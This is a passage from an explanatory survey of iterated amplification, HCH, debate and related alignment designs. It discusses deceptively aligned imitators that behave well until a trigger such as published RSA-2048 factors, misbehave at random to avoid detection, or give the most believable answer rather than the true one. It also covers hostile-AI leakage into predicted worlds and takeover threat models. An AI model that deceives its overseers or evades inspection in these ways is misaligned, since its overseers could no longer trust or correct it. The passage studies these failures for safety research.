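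Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The honest debater knows this from the quick test, but she doesn't know which one. If she challenges a range at random, she will attack a true claim 999 times out of 1,000, and the judge will see her lose. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is.

The same failure can occur in amplification, even though it has no dishonest debater. Suppose H doesn't know the quick test and splits the question into the same 1,000 ranges. The model M can't find factors, so its most accurate answer for each range is "probably no factor here". H treats each reply as a definite no and concludes that the number is prime. Every reply was reasonable, so checking a few of them would reveal no error. M might have given the right answer if H had asked the original question directly.

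This doesn't contradict Hubinger's argument about perfect imitation. In HCH, people could keep dividing the ranges until each person had one number to test, which would take around 10³⁰⁰ people, and one of them would find the factor. A real model can't imitate a tree of that size. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the more general point that a short computation by an AI may be far too long for the AI to write out in a form people can judge. In their post, Barnes and Christiano had no solution and thought the problem might be "an important quantitative limitation" for both amplification and debate. The problem affects alignment as well as ability, because a model with aims of its own could use arguments of this kind to support whichever false conclusions suited it.

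Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, allows a debater to resist such an argument without finding the error. It works as follows:

1. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The other model, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and argues that its probability should be higher or lower.
4. The debate continues about that subclaim, and the prover splits it again if necessary.

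In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is, it can't show that any of these estimates is wrong. But if we treat them as independent, the chance that all 1,000 ranges are empty is only

0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

so the argument no longer establishes that the number is prime.

The designers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, provided that a "stability" assumption holds. Roughly, the honest prover must have an argument whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. An honest argument with 1,000 necessary steps, each 99.9% certain, would fail just like the dishonest one. The prover would need a more stable argument, such as one with several separate lines of evidence, and the proof doesn't establish how often hard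 questions have one.

One researcher admired the mathematics but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive splitting, and wanted to see experiments. Another thought debate's practical value would depend on the cost of training models this way. In ordinary amplification, H could also ask M for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, but there would be no opponent with a reason to correct them.

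### Language models as the workers

By 2022, language models could do many small reading tasks well enough for researchers to use them in place of people. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought did this for questions about scientific papers. A programmer wrote a simple way to split the task into steps, ran it on papers with known answers, looked for the step that had failed, and improved it. The baseline was the method that Ought's research assistant, Elicit, used at the time, where a model answered from the single paragraph that seemed most relevant.

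| Question | Test items | Baseline | Final split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a medical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper contain? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about papers on language processing | 100 | 38% | 69% |

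The improvements were large, but they depended less on dividing up reasoning than the table suggests. For the placebo question, one part of the split copied how the researchers read a paper, by describing each group in the trial and deciding whether it had received a placebo. Nearly all the improvement came from another part, which asked about every paragraph in turn and combined the answers. A short program that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% without a language model, although it described the placebo correctly in only 10% of cases.

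The difficulty was often just finding the right text. When the baseline failed on the question about sticking to the treatment, it usually answered that the paper didn't mention this when it did. Giving the same model the right passages raised its accuracy from 53% to 77%, higher than the final split achieved. Other errors arose because a paragraph made no sense on its own. Adding explanations from earlier paragraphs helped the model identify experiments and groups, but for the treatment question it mostly added confusion.

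A model that knows the facts needed to answer a question may still fail to combine them. Reppert and colleagues cited work by Press and others on questions that combine several facts. When the model answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time. Having it ask and answer follow-up questions reduced this failure rate.

People wrote nearly all the splits in these programs, and each step used a general language model that followed written instructions and wasn't meant to copy a particular person. The programmers could see where an answer came from, which is the main safety benefit Ought wanted. But they found faulty steps by comparing the results with known answers, and an overseer won't have such answers for questions beyond human scale. Reppert and colleagues also worried that without better tools, training on outcomes would "eventually crush"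 this approach on performance.

Reading a model's reasoning steps is only useful if they are the real reason for its answer, and the model may have reached its answer in some other way. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* compares ordinary written reasoning with methods that divide a question into subquestions. One of these methods answers each subquestion separately. The decomposition methods performed well, and their steps were more faithful, meaning they better explained why the model answered as it did. More faithful steps help an overseer find bad reasoning, but they don't ensure that the reasoning is good.

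Other systems leave more of the splitting to the model. Recursive language models, for instance, decide how to divide an input too long to read at once and then call themselves on the parts. This spares the programmer the step that Wentworth considered hardest, but it also removes the person whose judgement imitative amplification was supposed to preserve. Sandoval (2025) proposed in *Task Decomposition for AI Control* that subproblems be isolated from one another to make a model's work easier to monitor, but in early tests on simple programming problems, the model completed fewer tasks when they were isolated.

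### Choosing among many attempts

A weak model can also improve at answer time without splitting the task. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on a standard set of real software bugs. A single attempt fixed 67.0% of them. With eight attempts per bug, at least one was correct for 79.0% of the bugs, but the system still had to identify which one. Using models to reject bad fixes and compare the remaining ones in pairs raised the success rate to 76.4%, a gain of 9.4 out of a possible 12 percentage points.

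The individual comparisons don't have to be very accurate. If a model picks the better of two fixes 60% of the time, a majority of 101 independent comparisons will be right about 98% of the time. As with voting in the tree, the benefit is limited when the comparisons share mistakes. No way of choosing helps when all eight attempts are wrong, and a badly chosen judge can make the system worse than a single attempt.

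The amount of context also mattered. In a test with another model, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept the candidate fixes the same but showed the judge more of the surrounding code, and the share of the available improvement that the judge captured rose from 24% to 40%. This is fairly direct evidence that a judge chooses worse when it sees only a fragment, which was also the problem in Ought's work with film reviews.

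None of these models imitated a human, and a fix counted as correct if it passed hidden software tests. The experiment is closer to the search that Saunders described than to HCH, because the system keeps whatever its own judges prefer. The experiment didn't test whether a fix that passed also did something harmful, so Yudkowsky's complaint about the cube solver applies too.

### When the model splits the work for people

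In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested people on the kind of oversight that amplification is meant to improve. Their 416 raters answered 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. In one version, Google's Gemini divided each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater, who could also change Gemini's answers. Shi and colleagues then took the most common answer from three raters.

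With this help, the raters' accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. It rose by 11.5 percentage points on questions that Gemini answered correctly by itself, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong, where the raters corrected the model less often.

On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters mostly reviewed its answers. The effect also appeared on questions about harmful behaviour, where raters correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help but 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. Their accuracy on safe plans rose.

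Shi and colleagues cautioned that these comparisons between conditions didn't prove that the help had caused the differences. The model also chose the subquestions for the raters, whereas H would choose them and could ask about whatever seemed suspicious. But H relies on the model's replies too, and any mistake that H accepts becomes part of what the next model learns.

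## Whether training yields a faithful imitator

Even if H never accepted a mistake, the next model might learn something other than what H was teaching, because training rewards answers that match H's but doesn't control how the model reaches them.

### Answering like Bob

Suppose developers train a model on the answers of a person named Bob. It might learn to predict what Bob would write, as the developers intend. It might instead pursue another goal that happened to produce Bob's answers throughout training, like the maze agent that looked for red things when every door was red. Or it might have a goal of its own and know that training changes models that answer differently from Bob, so it copies him until training ends. Hubinger and his co-authors called this third case deceptive alignment. All three models can have the same training loss.

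Hubinger therefore didn't rely on the loss alone to defend imitation. He told a critic that if developers know only that a model behaves like Bob, the model clearly isn't safe to amplify and probably wasn't safe to train. Its real objective would probably be something that merely correlated with imitating Bob. He thought amplifying the real Bob would very likely be safe, so he wanted a model that was actually trying to imitate the amplified Bob.

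But an agent that sincerely tries to imitate someone can also be dangerous. For example, it might try to take over other computers because more computing power would make its imitation more accurate. Hubinger believed that some fairly simple kinds of imitator avoid this. Their goal would concern only the answer they give, not the state of the wider world, and learning new facts wouldn't change their idea of what counts as their answer. He acknowledged some remaining problems, such as imitators that build successors, and thought a suitable decision theory could deal with them. This is the kind of model developers should aim for, but they still need a way to get it from training and to know that they have it.

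### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger set out his remedy in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which develops a suggestion by Christiano. The aim is a model that always behaves acceptably. It may make honest mistakes or fail to do anything interesting, but it may not deceive the overseer.

Ordinary adversarial training needs an actual input that makes the model misbehave, and Christiano gave an example of one that developers couldn't produce. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody had found. A deceptive model could behave well until the two primes appear in its input. It can check them by multiplying them, but developers would have to find them to run the test. If someone later publishes the primes, the model may encounter them after its release. A simpler trigger would be any date after training ends.

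In the relaxed version, the adversary only has to describe such an input. The overseer then estimates

risk ≈ the largest value of P(α) × P(harm | α)

where α is a description, P(α) is the chance that the model will meet an input that fits it, and P(harm | α) is the chance that the model then behaves unacceptably. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model will read the factors, and a 30% chance that it would then turn on its users. The estimated risk is 3%, and nobody had to factor the number. Far-fetched descriptions add little because P(α) is tiny.

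The overseer is Amp(M), the assisted human. Developers train M to lower both the imitation loss and the risk that Amp(M) estimates. Hubinger compared this with intermittent oversight, where Amp(M) inspects the model each time the developers update the system the model is imitating. Between inspections, a model might become deceptive and hide it. Training on the overseer's estimate could steer the model away from deception before it starts. But this also rewards the model for passing inspection, which could produce a dangerous model whose inner workings are too obscure for the overseer to detect the danger.

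### Where the oversight could fail

An overseer who relies on the model's help can't inspect it properly if the model is already deceptive. Hubinger would use an older, trusted version to help with the inspection and search the saved versions for the first bad one. If every version after that one is also bad, the overseer can halve the range with each inspection, so searching 1,000 versions takes about ten inspections. This works only if the overseer inspects the model before it can deceive the older version.

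The overseer, Amp(M), must also be right when it estimates that the risk is low, and the adversary must be able to find at least one plausible failure in any dangerous model. Hubinger thought this search would be easier than it sounds because the overseer starts out uncertain and the developers can count every doubt against the model. But that strictness makes it harder for training to find a competitive model that is transparent enough to convince the overseer it is safe, which the approach also requires. He saw little chance for the approach if no transparency technique can achieve this.

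Some models would be hard to judge even with good tools. A model may have no bad intentions now but develop them if it has longer to think or learns more about its situation. Another may have learned to predict the overseer's verdicts and misbehave only when it expects to pass. If a model searches for or trains other policies, checking its goal won't show that those policies are safe.

Random failures have no trigger for an adversary to describe. Suppose a model gives m answers in training, all acceptable, and n answers of the same kind after its release. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, the chance of at least one unacceptable answer after release is

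n / (m + n + 1)

With a million answers in training, this is about 50% if the model gives another million afterwards, and about 1% if it gives only 10,000. But people use a successful model heavily, so n may be much larger than m.

A deceptive model that can't distinguish training from use could also misbehave at random, succeeding if it first misbehaves after its release. If it handles as many cases in training as in use, the best rate of misbehavior gives it a 25% chance of success. If it handles 99 times as many in training, the chance falls to about 0.4%. These limits hold only if the developers make training and use indistinguishable, which is difficult if the model is looking for differences.

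### The case that imitators are probably safe

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind find most of these scenarios implausible. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy hosts a preprint of their paper on its website. The current version is in *AI Magazine*, on a page that Google DeepMind dated November 2025.

Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans very badly in both respects. An advanced imitator should be a good one, so they think anyone who expects it to cause extinction needs a very careful argument.

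A critic replied that nobody knows what a person would do with such power, because no person has had it. This objection matters more for imitative amplification than for imitating one ordinary person, because the model learns to copy someone with a vast number of assistants, and there are no historical examples of how such a person behaves.

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an imitator could cause extinction. Two come from Yudkowsky, and one each from Christiano, the AI researcher David Krueger, the writer Gwern Branwen, and Hubinger and his co-authors. They note that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct and that Branwen doesn't think his scenario likely. Four of the arguments are easy to summarise:

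| Argument | How the imitator becomes dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director (Yudkowsky, 2008) | Good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and the part that chooses may seize resources to predict better | Its choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation, so it has no reason to think they can |
| Simplicity of optimality (Krueger, 2019) | "Achieve X as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would" | No human in the data takes over the world to make sure of X |
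| Character destiny (Branwen, 2022) | The model decides that it is continuing a story about an AI that takes over | A human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would work |
| Rational subroutine (Yudkowsky, 2023) | To simulate human planning, the model must contain a planner, which finds that control over people serves its ends | The planner outputs a plan, but nothing in the model carries it out |

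### The Cartesian demon

Christiano's 2016 argument concerns a predictor that weighs a huge range of explanations for its data, favoring simple ones. Suppose the data are human answers. One explanation is that people on Earth wrote them. Another begins with intelligent beings in another, simulated universe, who suspect that a predictor somewhere includes them among its explanations. They broadcast data copied from random worlds that look important and easy to exploit. By luck, one broadcast matches our human answers exactly, so the predictor gives this explanation weight. At a crucial moment, the beings broadcast a false answer that leads us to build an AI that serves them. Cohen and Hutter named this scenario after the demon that Descartes imagined deceiving him about everything he saw.

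Their reply compares how much information each explanation needs:

without the beings: D + W + L

with the beings: B + W + L

D is the number of bits needed to describe the class of important and exploitable worlds. W is the number needed to pick out our world from that class, and L is the number needed to locate the source of the human answers within it. B is the number needed to describe beings who choose worlds from the same class. These beings also have to choose the right location, so L appears in both lines and gives them no advantage. This counts against Christiano's earlier suggestion that locating the data takes so much information that there is room for a better explanation.

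The argument then depends on whether B is smaller than D. Cohen and Hutter think B is larger, because being intelligent doesn't by itself lead anyone to attempt such a scheme. The beings would have to ignore the resources it would take and the fact that it would probably be futile, and they could never verify that it had worked. If B were 20 bits larger than D, the predictor would give the beings about a millionth of the weight it gives the explanation without them. Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings were the simpler explanation, we should believe that a demon is producing our own observations.

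The point about L seems right, and Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano didn't dispute it when they first raised it, though they later struggled to get clarity from him. The comparison of B with D is an untested judgement. Even a millionth of the weight could matter, because the beings' explanation predicts the same answers as the honest one until the betrayal, so the evidence before then doesn't count against it. But the argument concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and Hubinger thought practical approximations might be completely fine.

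### Whether training would remove a deceptive part

Deceptive alignment is a more direct threat to ordinary neural networks. In Cohen and Hutter's version, part of the network is an agent with a goal. The agent believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its answers in training affect how its parameters change, and that its later answers will affect the world. It therefore has the network imitate people well during training so that its goal survives. Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper claimed only that this might happen, and that its examples were about reinforcement learning.

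They first dispute the beliefs. The agent exists only because it helps the network predict people. It can treat the world as ending when each computation ends, since nothing that happens later matters to the prediction. It may know a lot about Earth without ever considering that its choices could affect Earth. It also doesn't need a view about which part of the world "it" is, because planning programs work without one.

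Their other reply concerns what training does to the network's parameters. To imitate a human, a deceptive network must contain something that computes what the human would write. During training, the agent inside it only has to approve that output, which Cohen and Hutter remark a rock could do. Training should therefore replace the agent with a fixed "yes" and use its parameters for something more useful, such as identifying exceptions. The agent can't easily protect itself. It can only approve or reject the human answer, while each training step may change millions of parameters. Approving the answer doesn't reduce all those changes to zero, and rejecting it would make things worse for the agent.

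The same parameters might serve both the agent and the imitation. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If training continues with pictures only, the network slowly loses its ability to recognise artists. They expect the agent to fade in the same way, but acknowledge that this isn't a "knockdown argument". The argument depends on the network's design, and they are less sure of it when different parts of the network share parameters.

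How quickly the agent would fade also matters, because if training stops before it is gone, the developers have a deceptive model with an excellent imitation score. A language model's training data also includes a lot about how developers train and release language models, so the model could at least form the beliefs that Cohen and Hutter consider unlikely. Their argument is a reason to think deceptive imitators are less likely, but it doesn't replace Hubinger's inspection. They limit their conclusion to imitation, and consider systems trained to plan over long periods much more dangerous.

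### Asking when unsure

An imitator could also ask the person it imitates what to do when its explanations of that person's behavior disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and asks the human with the remaining probability.

Suppose one plausible explanation gives Bob a 70% chance of answering yes and another gives him 40%. The imitator could use the lower estimate for each answer, saying yes 40% of the time and no 30% of the time, and ask Bob the remaining 30% of the time. If a demon favours a false answer that the honest explanation rules out, the lower estimate for that answer is zero, so the imitator won't give it. One system could then replace Yudkowsky's million predictors, as long as the honest explanation is among those it considers.

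Cohen and colleagues proved that the questions become rare and that an event that is unlikely with the human in charge stays fairly unlikely with the imitator. Commenters noted that such reasoning is hard in a complicated world. The approach also preserves any dangers the human brings.

### Predicting a future that has gone wrong

A perfectly honest predictor could still give a hostile answer if it predicted that a hostile AI would be the author. This worry arises when developers use prediction to get more than ordinary imitation can provide. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the abilities of the people it copies. A predictor could go further by predicting people it has never seen, such as alignment researchers in a future where the field has advanced, but it would still be limited to what some conceivable human could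 write.

However, the predictor correctly assigns some probability to futures in which a hostile AI has taken over and writes the papers that researchers would have written. One commenter on a post about HCH thought that such AI could influence iterated amplification too, because the predicted person lives in a predicted world.

The commenter at first thought this manageable but later called it a serious problem. The leakage depends on the chance of a takeover per unit of time multiplied by the amount of amplification. That chance will probably be much higher by the time people can build such a system than it is today. Suppose the system predicts a researcher's next two weeks of work, gives the result to another copy at the start of the same two weeks, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the chance of a takeover is 1% a year, each step has about a 0.04% chance of containing text from a hostile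 AI. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 32%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the total is still nearly 4%.

The commenter thought that having many copies work in parallel would avoid the problem, but that requires work that can be divided among them. Asking the human helps with a two-week prediction because a real researcher can do the two weeks of work, but no one today can say what a researcher would write in an advanced future.

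### How a person learns over weeks

A faithful imitation of a researcher would also have to learn as the researcher does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that imitation can't do this in practice. He imagined a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error over a million steps. A transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, watches the program and learns to predict its moves. The developers then freeze the transformer's parameters and let it play.

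Byrnes didn't expect the transformer to keep improving beyond anything it had seen, as the original program would. The program improves by changing its parameters at every step, but the transformer would have to compute the effect of millions of such changes with its own parameters fixed. An ideal predictor that considered every possible program would find the learning program, but no real predictor can search so widely.

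Byrnes applied this to people with a thought experiment. Developers remove everything about linear algebra from a language model's training data, then give the finished model several linear algebra textbooks. The model can't understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, which depends on other ideas. It has to work through all these ideas in a fixed number of steps each time it writes a word. A student would need weeks or months, but each idea she learned would change how she read the next page. Byrnes predicted that the model couldn't build on the textbooks.

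The best reply was that a model can write notes, so that what it works out by the end of one pass becomes text it can use at the start of the next. By writing a long series of notes, it can take any number of steps. Reinforcement learning could also teach it to write explanations that it will understand quickly. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook, which the model again has to understand from scratch. Even if the student could send her finished notes back to herself before the course, she would still need weeks to learn the subject.

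Another commenter thought Byrnes had found a limit of transformers rather than of imitation. A network with a large memory that it updates as it reads could, in principle, learn for much longer. One reader trained a small network of this kind to imitate a simple learning strategy for 50 steps, and it kept learning up to step 100. This is a counterexample, but on a toy problem, and Byrnes doubted that any such method would be practical at the scale of human learning.

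Developers could also periodically retrain the model on its own best reasoning. Byrnes replied that the safety argument for pure imitation would then no longer apply, because the model's behaviour would also depend on the new training. A model that learned Pac-Man from people who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if further training rewarded only the score.

Imitative amplification doesn't fit Byrnes's picture exactly, because it updates the model's parameters in every round but still trains only on H's answers. He also doubted that any closed system of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into itself, but he left the question open. Whether amplification can do this depends largely on H. If H works for ten minutes at a time and never comes to understand linear algebra, H's answers may not contain the understanding that the next model is supposed to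 learn.

### Why laboratories turned to checkable answers

Wei Dai raised a similar doubt based on what AI companies were doing. It seemed to him that they were improving their models mainly through reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check (often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), and that language models reasoned too poorly for iterated amplification to improve them without limit. He asked whether the problem was language models, human reasoning, or reasoning itself. If it was human reasoning, HCH was never going to work.

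The two methods have a similar structure but learn from different things:

| Step | Imitative amplification | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Any question that H can begin to split | A question whose answer a program can check |
| Do the slow work | H asks the model subquestions and combines the replies | The model writes many long attempts |
| Decide what is right | H's own answer becomes the target | The program accepts or rejects each attempt |
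| Train | The model learns to give H's answer in one step | The model becomes more likely to write attempts like those that passed |
| Repeat | H has a better assistant | The model can solve harder questions |

Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. In 200 attempts, it has an 87% chance of at least one success. A checker identifies the successful attempt, even if it can't solve the problem itself, and training makes similar attempts more likely. In amplification, H would have to recognise the right answer or produce it by splitting the problem. The checker also corrects mistakes that H can't correct. If H thinks that 5 + 9 is 13, the imitator learns the same mistake, but a program that has the correct total rejects that answer.

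One person who answered Wei Dai thought all three explanations played some part, but that HCH was limited mainly because reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. It is often much easier to get more evidence than to deduce the answer, and in chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until no amount of thought helps. The commenter also saw some of amplification's logic in the companies' method, in which a model takes a long time to solve a problem and then trains to solve it faster. This suggests that such a loop works well when something outside it can correct it, but doesn't establish that it works when H's judgement is the only standard.

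Mathematics allows that kind of correction, because a program can check a formal proof step by step. AI systems now do mathematical research that could once have served as a test of whether HCH was missing something. This is some evidence against Byrnes's broader suspicion that language models struggle beyond the concepts in their training data. When a reader pointed to a new system that seemed to progress as human mathematicians do, Byrnes replied that it relied on a proof checker to identify valid proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed.

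They don't show that an imitated human, or a tree of them, could have done the same. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), all the leading language models of the time were reinforcement learning agents that began as predictors of text. Developers penalise such an agent for moving too far from the original predictor, in the hope that it won't do anything a trusted person wouldn't. Cohen and colleagues found this safeguard unreliable. If the agent is certain to take an action that the predictor gave a one-in-a-million chance, one common form of the penalty is only about 20 bits, which a large enough reward can outweigh. An agent trained this way can therefore become very capable without remaining a faithful imitator.

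A mathematician doesn't need a faithful imitator to trust a proof, because if a proof checker accepts it, the theorem holds whatever objective the model learned. No program can check advice on economic policy in this way, so the model's objective still matters there.

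## Designs that came out of the debate

When no program can check an answer, people need an overseer who knows enough to judge it. Christiano and others proposed several designs that give the overseer more information or build the overseer's judgement into the model's planning.

| Design | Public by | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Strong HCH | March 2018 | People can only use what fits in a short message |
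| Meta-execution | 2018 | A message can corrupt whoever reads it |
| Universality | January 2019 | The overseer may know less than the model |
| Imitative generalisation | January 2021 | Models learn things from data that nobody has written down |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | December 2021 | A model may say what people would believe, not what it knows |
| Byrnes's approval-directed agents | 2026 | An agent can win approval by deceiving people |

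Byrnes cites Yudkowsky and Wentworth among his reasons for rejecting iterated amplification. For the earlier designs, the table only matches designs to problems and doesn't imply that a critic prompted the design. For example, Yudkowsky's 2018 critique can't have prompted strong HCH, because in the text MIRI published he already described people passing around each other's phone numbers, which is roughly how strong HCH works.

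### Strong HCH

*Epistemology of HCH* notes that researchers now call Christiano's original tree "weak HCH". In weak HCH, members exchange plain text, and each assistant disappears after answering one question. In strong HCH, messages can also contain pointers, which are references to other messages or to assistants. A person can pass a pointer on without looking at what it refers to.

Suppose H has 15 minutes to find the largest number in a list of a million. Reading the list at two seconds per number would take more than three weeks without a break, so in weak HCH, H couldn't finish reading the question. With pointers, the question is "What is the largest number in L?", where L refers to the list.

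1. H opens L and sees "the list with first half A and second half B". A and B are pointers too.
2. H asks one assistant for the largest number in A and another for the largest in B, without opening either.
3. The assistants do the same with their halves. After 20 levels, each list contains a single number, which someone reads and returns.
4. On the way back up, each person returns the larger of the two numbers they receive.

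This takes about two million people, but none of them sees more than two numbers. Replies can also contain pointers, so the tree could return a sorted list that no one has read in full.

Pointers to assistants let H ask follow-up questions. Ought describes how H might create an assistant, version 1, who hasn't seen anything yet. When H asks a question, H gets a reply and a pointer to version 2, who remembers the exchange. H can then ask version 2 to explain the reply. Version 1 still exists, so H can also ask version 1 the same question in different words to see whether the wording mattered.

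Nobody can change a message after sending it. Christiano chose this rule because it leaves everyone with the simple job of giving a helpful answer to whoever asked. If people could also edit shared records, they would need to know what everyone relying on those records expected.

Strong HCH fits Christiano's picture of a theory spread over several people, because someone working on the theory can keep going back to the person responsible for constraint A. But developers can't save a real person's state of mind and restart it later. Ought instead has a different person read the record of the conversation and continue from there. That person lacks whatever the first one understood but didn't write down, so the problem of catching up returns.

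One explanation of strong HCH compares its members to ants in a colony. Knowledge builds up in a shared memory, and the people are workers in a larger system that might design a rocket even if none of them knows calculus. This responds to the doubts about what people can do in a day, but it also makes the tree more like Yudkowsky's Chinese room. Another reader asked why the tree would still need a human manager. If an assistant is already more capable than H, the best strategy may be to keep asking the same assistant to continue, in which case H's judgement contributes very little.

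### Meta-execution

Meta-execution uses these pointers so that no one reads a whole message. When someone in the tree would normally read a message and decide what to do, a second tree makes the decision. It receives the question "What should someone do after receiving message 1?", with a pointer in place of the text of message 1.

After the second tree decides what to do, other people turn the decision into text. They ask for the text's first character, then for the rest, and keep splitting these questions until each can be answered yes or no.

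Christiano gave the whole process a budget, such as a billion operations. Looking at a message or sending one uses one operation, and anyone who asks a question must give the assistant part of their budget. Pointers make some of the work reusable. If a person chooses an action without opening a pointer, that action works for anything the pointer might refer to. For example, "Ask for the largest number in each half" works for every list that has two halves. But like other low-bandwidth oversight, meta-execution loses skills that depend on context.

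Ought suggested two further tools for mistakes that nobody can see from their own place in the tree. One turns the whole tree of questions and answers into an object that people can examine through pointers. H could then ask others whether, say, two branches had made contradictory assumptions. Ought saw that this might be circular, because people would have to examine a huge computation by reasoning about it in small pieces, and they may be bad at reasoning that way.

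The other tool keeps everyone's notes open after they answer. If someone later corrects a note, the system marks the answers that relied on it as out of date, and people revise them one at a time. This would reduce the risk that one bad answer near the top ruins everything, as long as somebody eventually notices the error.

### Universality

An overseer who can handle any text may still know less than the model, so pointers alone don't provide informed oversight. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define what it means for an overseer to know everything the model knows. He thought the alignment of iterated amplification largely depended on whether HCH met the definition.

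Take an overseer A and a program C. We can find out what A believes by asking. C might be a chess program that can't answer questions, but we can still work out what it must believe about a position if it is trying to win. A dominates C if we would trust A over any beliefs that we could reasonably attribute to C. In symbols, for every quantity X,

E[X | Φ] = E[E_A(X) | Φ]

where E is our own expectation, E_A(X) is A's estimate of X, and Φ is any simple fact about what A and C believe.

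Suppose an overseer A gives a bridge a 90% chance of surviving a storm, while the behaviour of a program C implies a 20% chance. If A dominates C, we will still say 90% after learning both figures. If C's figure would change our minds, then it may reflect something that A has missed. No fixed overseer can dominate every program, so Christiano let A grow with C. A family of overseers is universal if, for each program, it contains an overseer that dominates that program, ideally using only a constant factor more computation than the program does.

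This fills a gap in the argument for training on an overseer's judgement. If a model chooses one plan over another because the overseer rates it higher, we need a reason to believe the plan is better. A universal overseer gives us one, because we trust its estimate even after taking into account everything the model believes. Christiano's example was a model that designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor would work, a universal overseer knows about it. The model could still fool the overseer by luck, if it acted on an assumption that seemed silly but turned out to be true.

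The definition depends on whose expectation we use. If Alice is the overseer and we know something she doesn't, we won't always defer to her. One commenter pointed out that a random number we have just thought of is enough to make the equation fail. The problem is bigger for people limited to small messages. They can't use everything they know, so they can't be universal from the point of view of someone who can. Christiano considered this a defect of his definition and hoped that someone would find a better one.

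Christiano worried most about programs that training finds by trial and error and keeps because they work. Suppose training produces a simulation that predicts events in a room by tracking every atom. If Alice is in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about her, but nothing in it is labelled "Alice". To know what the simulation implies about her, the overseer has to discover how the atoms relate to people. Christiano hoped this search wouldn't be much harder than the one that found the simulation. But he didn't think any of his practical candidates for A, such as HCH with tools for looking inside C, would be universal without further ideas.

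### Inaccessible information

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) described what an overseer might be unable to learn. He called information accessible if we can check it, or if a model that has learned to report things we can check will also report it correctly. What Alice will say is accessible because we can wait and see, but what she is thinking may not be, even though a model that predicts her well probably has some representation of her thoughts. Similarly, we can check what a bank statement shows more easily than how much money we really have.

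Developers could ask the model about Alice's thoughts anyway, and reward answers that are plausible and consistent. Christiano mainly worried that the model would learn what he called the instrumental policy, which is to give whatever answer scores best. When someone asks whether Alice is happy, a model following this policy predicts which answer the person will find most believable and gives that one.

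Suppose people label 1,000 answers for training and make ten mistakes. An honest model matches 990 of the labels, while the instrumental policy matches all 1,000. If the people make no mistakes, the two tie, so the score doesn't favour honesty. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* makes a similar point about a model that relies on something like the laws of gravity. If we train it to describe what it has learned, many descriptions will seem plausible to us but have little to do with the truth.

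This threatened amplification because H can only use what H already knows, can look up or can work out, along with the model's outputs. If none of these provides some fact that a rival system has learned, H's answers won't contain it and the next model won't learn it from them. More rounds don't help if each round leaves out the same knowledge. In Christiano's 2016 terms, the gap between accessible and inaccessible knowledge is an obstruction.

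He expected the missing knowledge to matter a great deal. He imagined a company that made every decision by testing what it could easily measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, and it would use up its customers' goodwill, because neither loss would show up in the tests. An AI that could draw on inaccessible knowledge might do much better. It could also be dangerous, because its goal might be something easy to measure, and human flourishing is not easy to measure.

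Christiano concluded that amplification and debate probably couldn't solve alignment on their own, and that there was a significant chance of needing "ideas that look totally different". He still thought iterated amplification was by far the best concrete strategy to start scaling up, and didn't know of another approach that made progress on this problem. When Wei Dai asked whether he had become more pessimistic, he answered that he was only trying to pin down the hard cases. A reviewer was less hopeful about a fix, and thought any method for accessing this knowledge would probably create a new weakness or drawback.

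### Imitative generalisation

One design lets people learn the knowledge they lack from the same data as the model. Christiano called his version "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who had worked on it with him at OpenAI, explained a simpler version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

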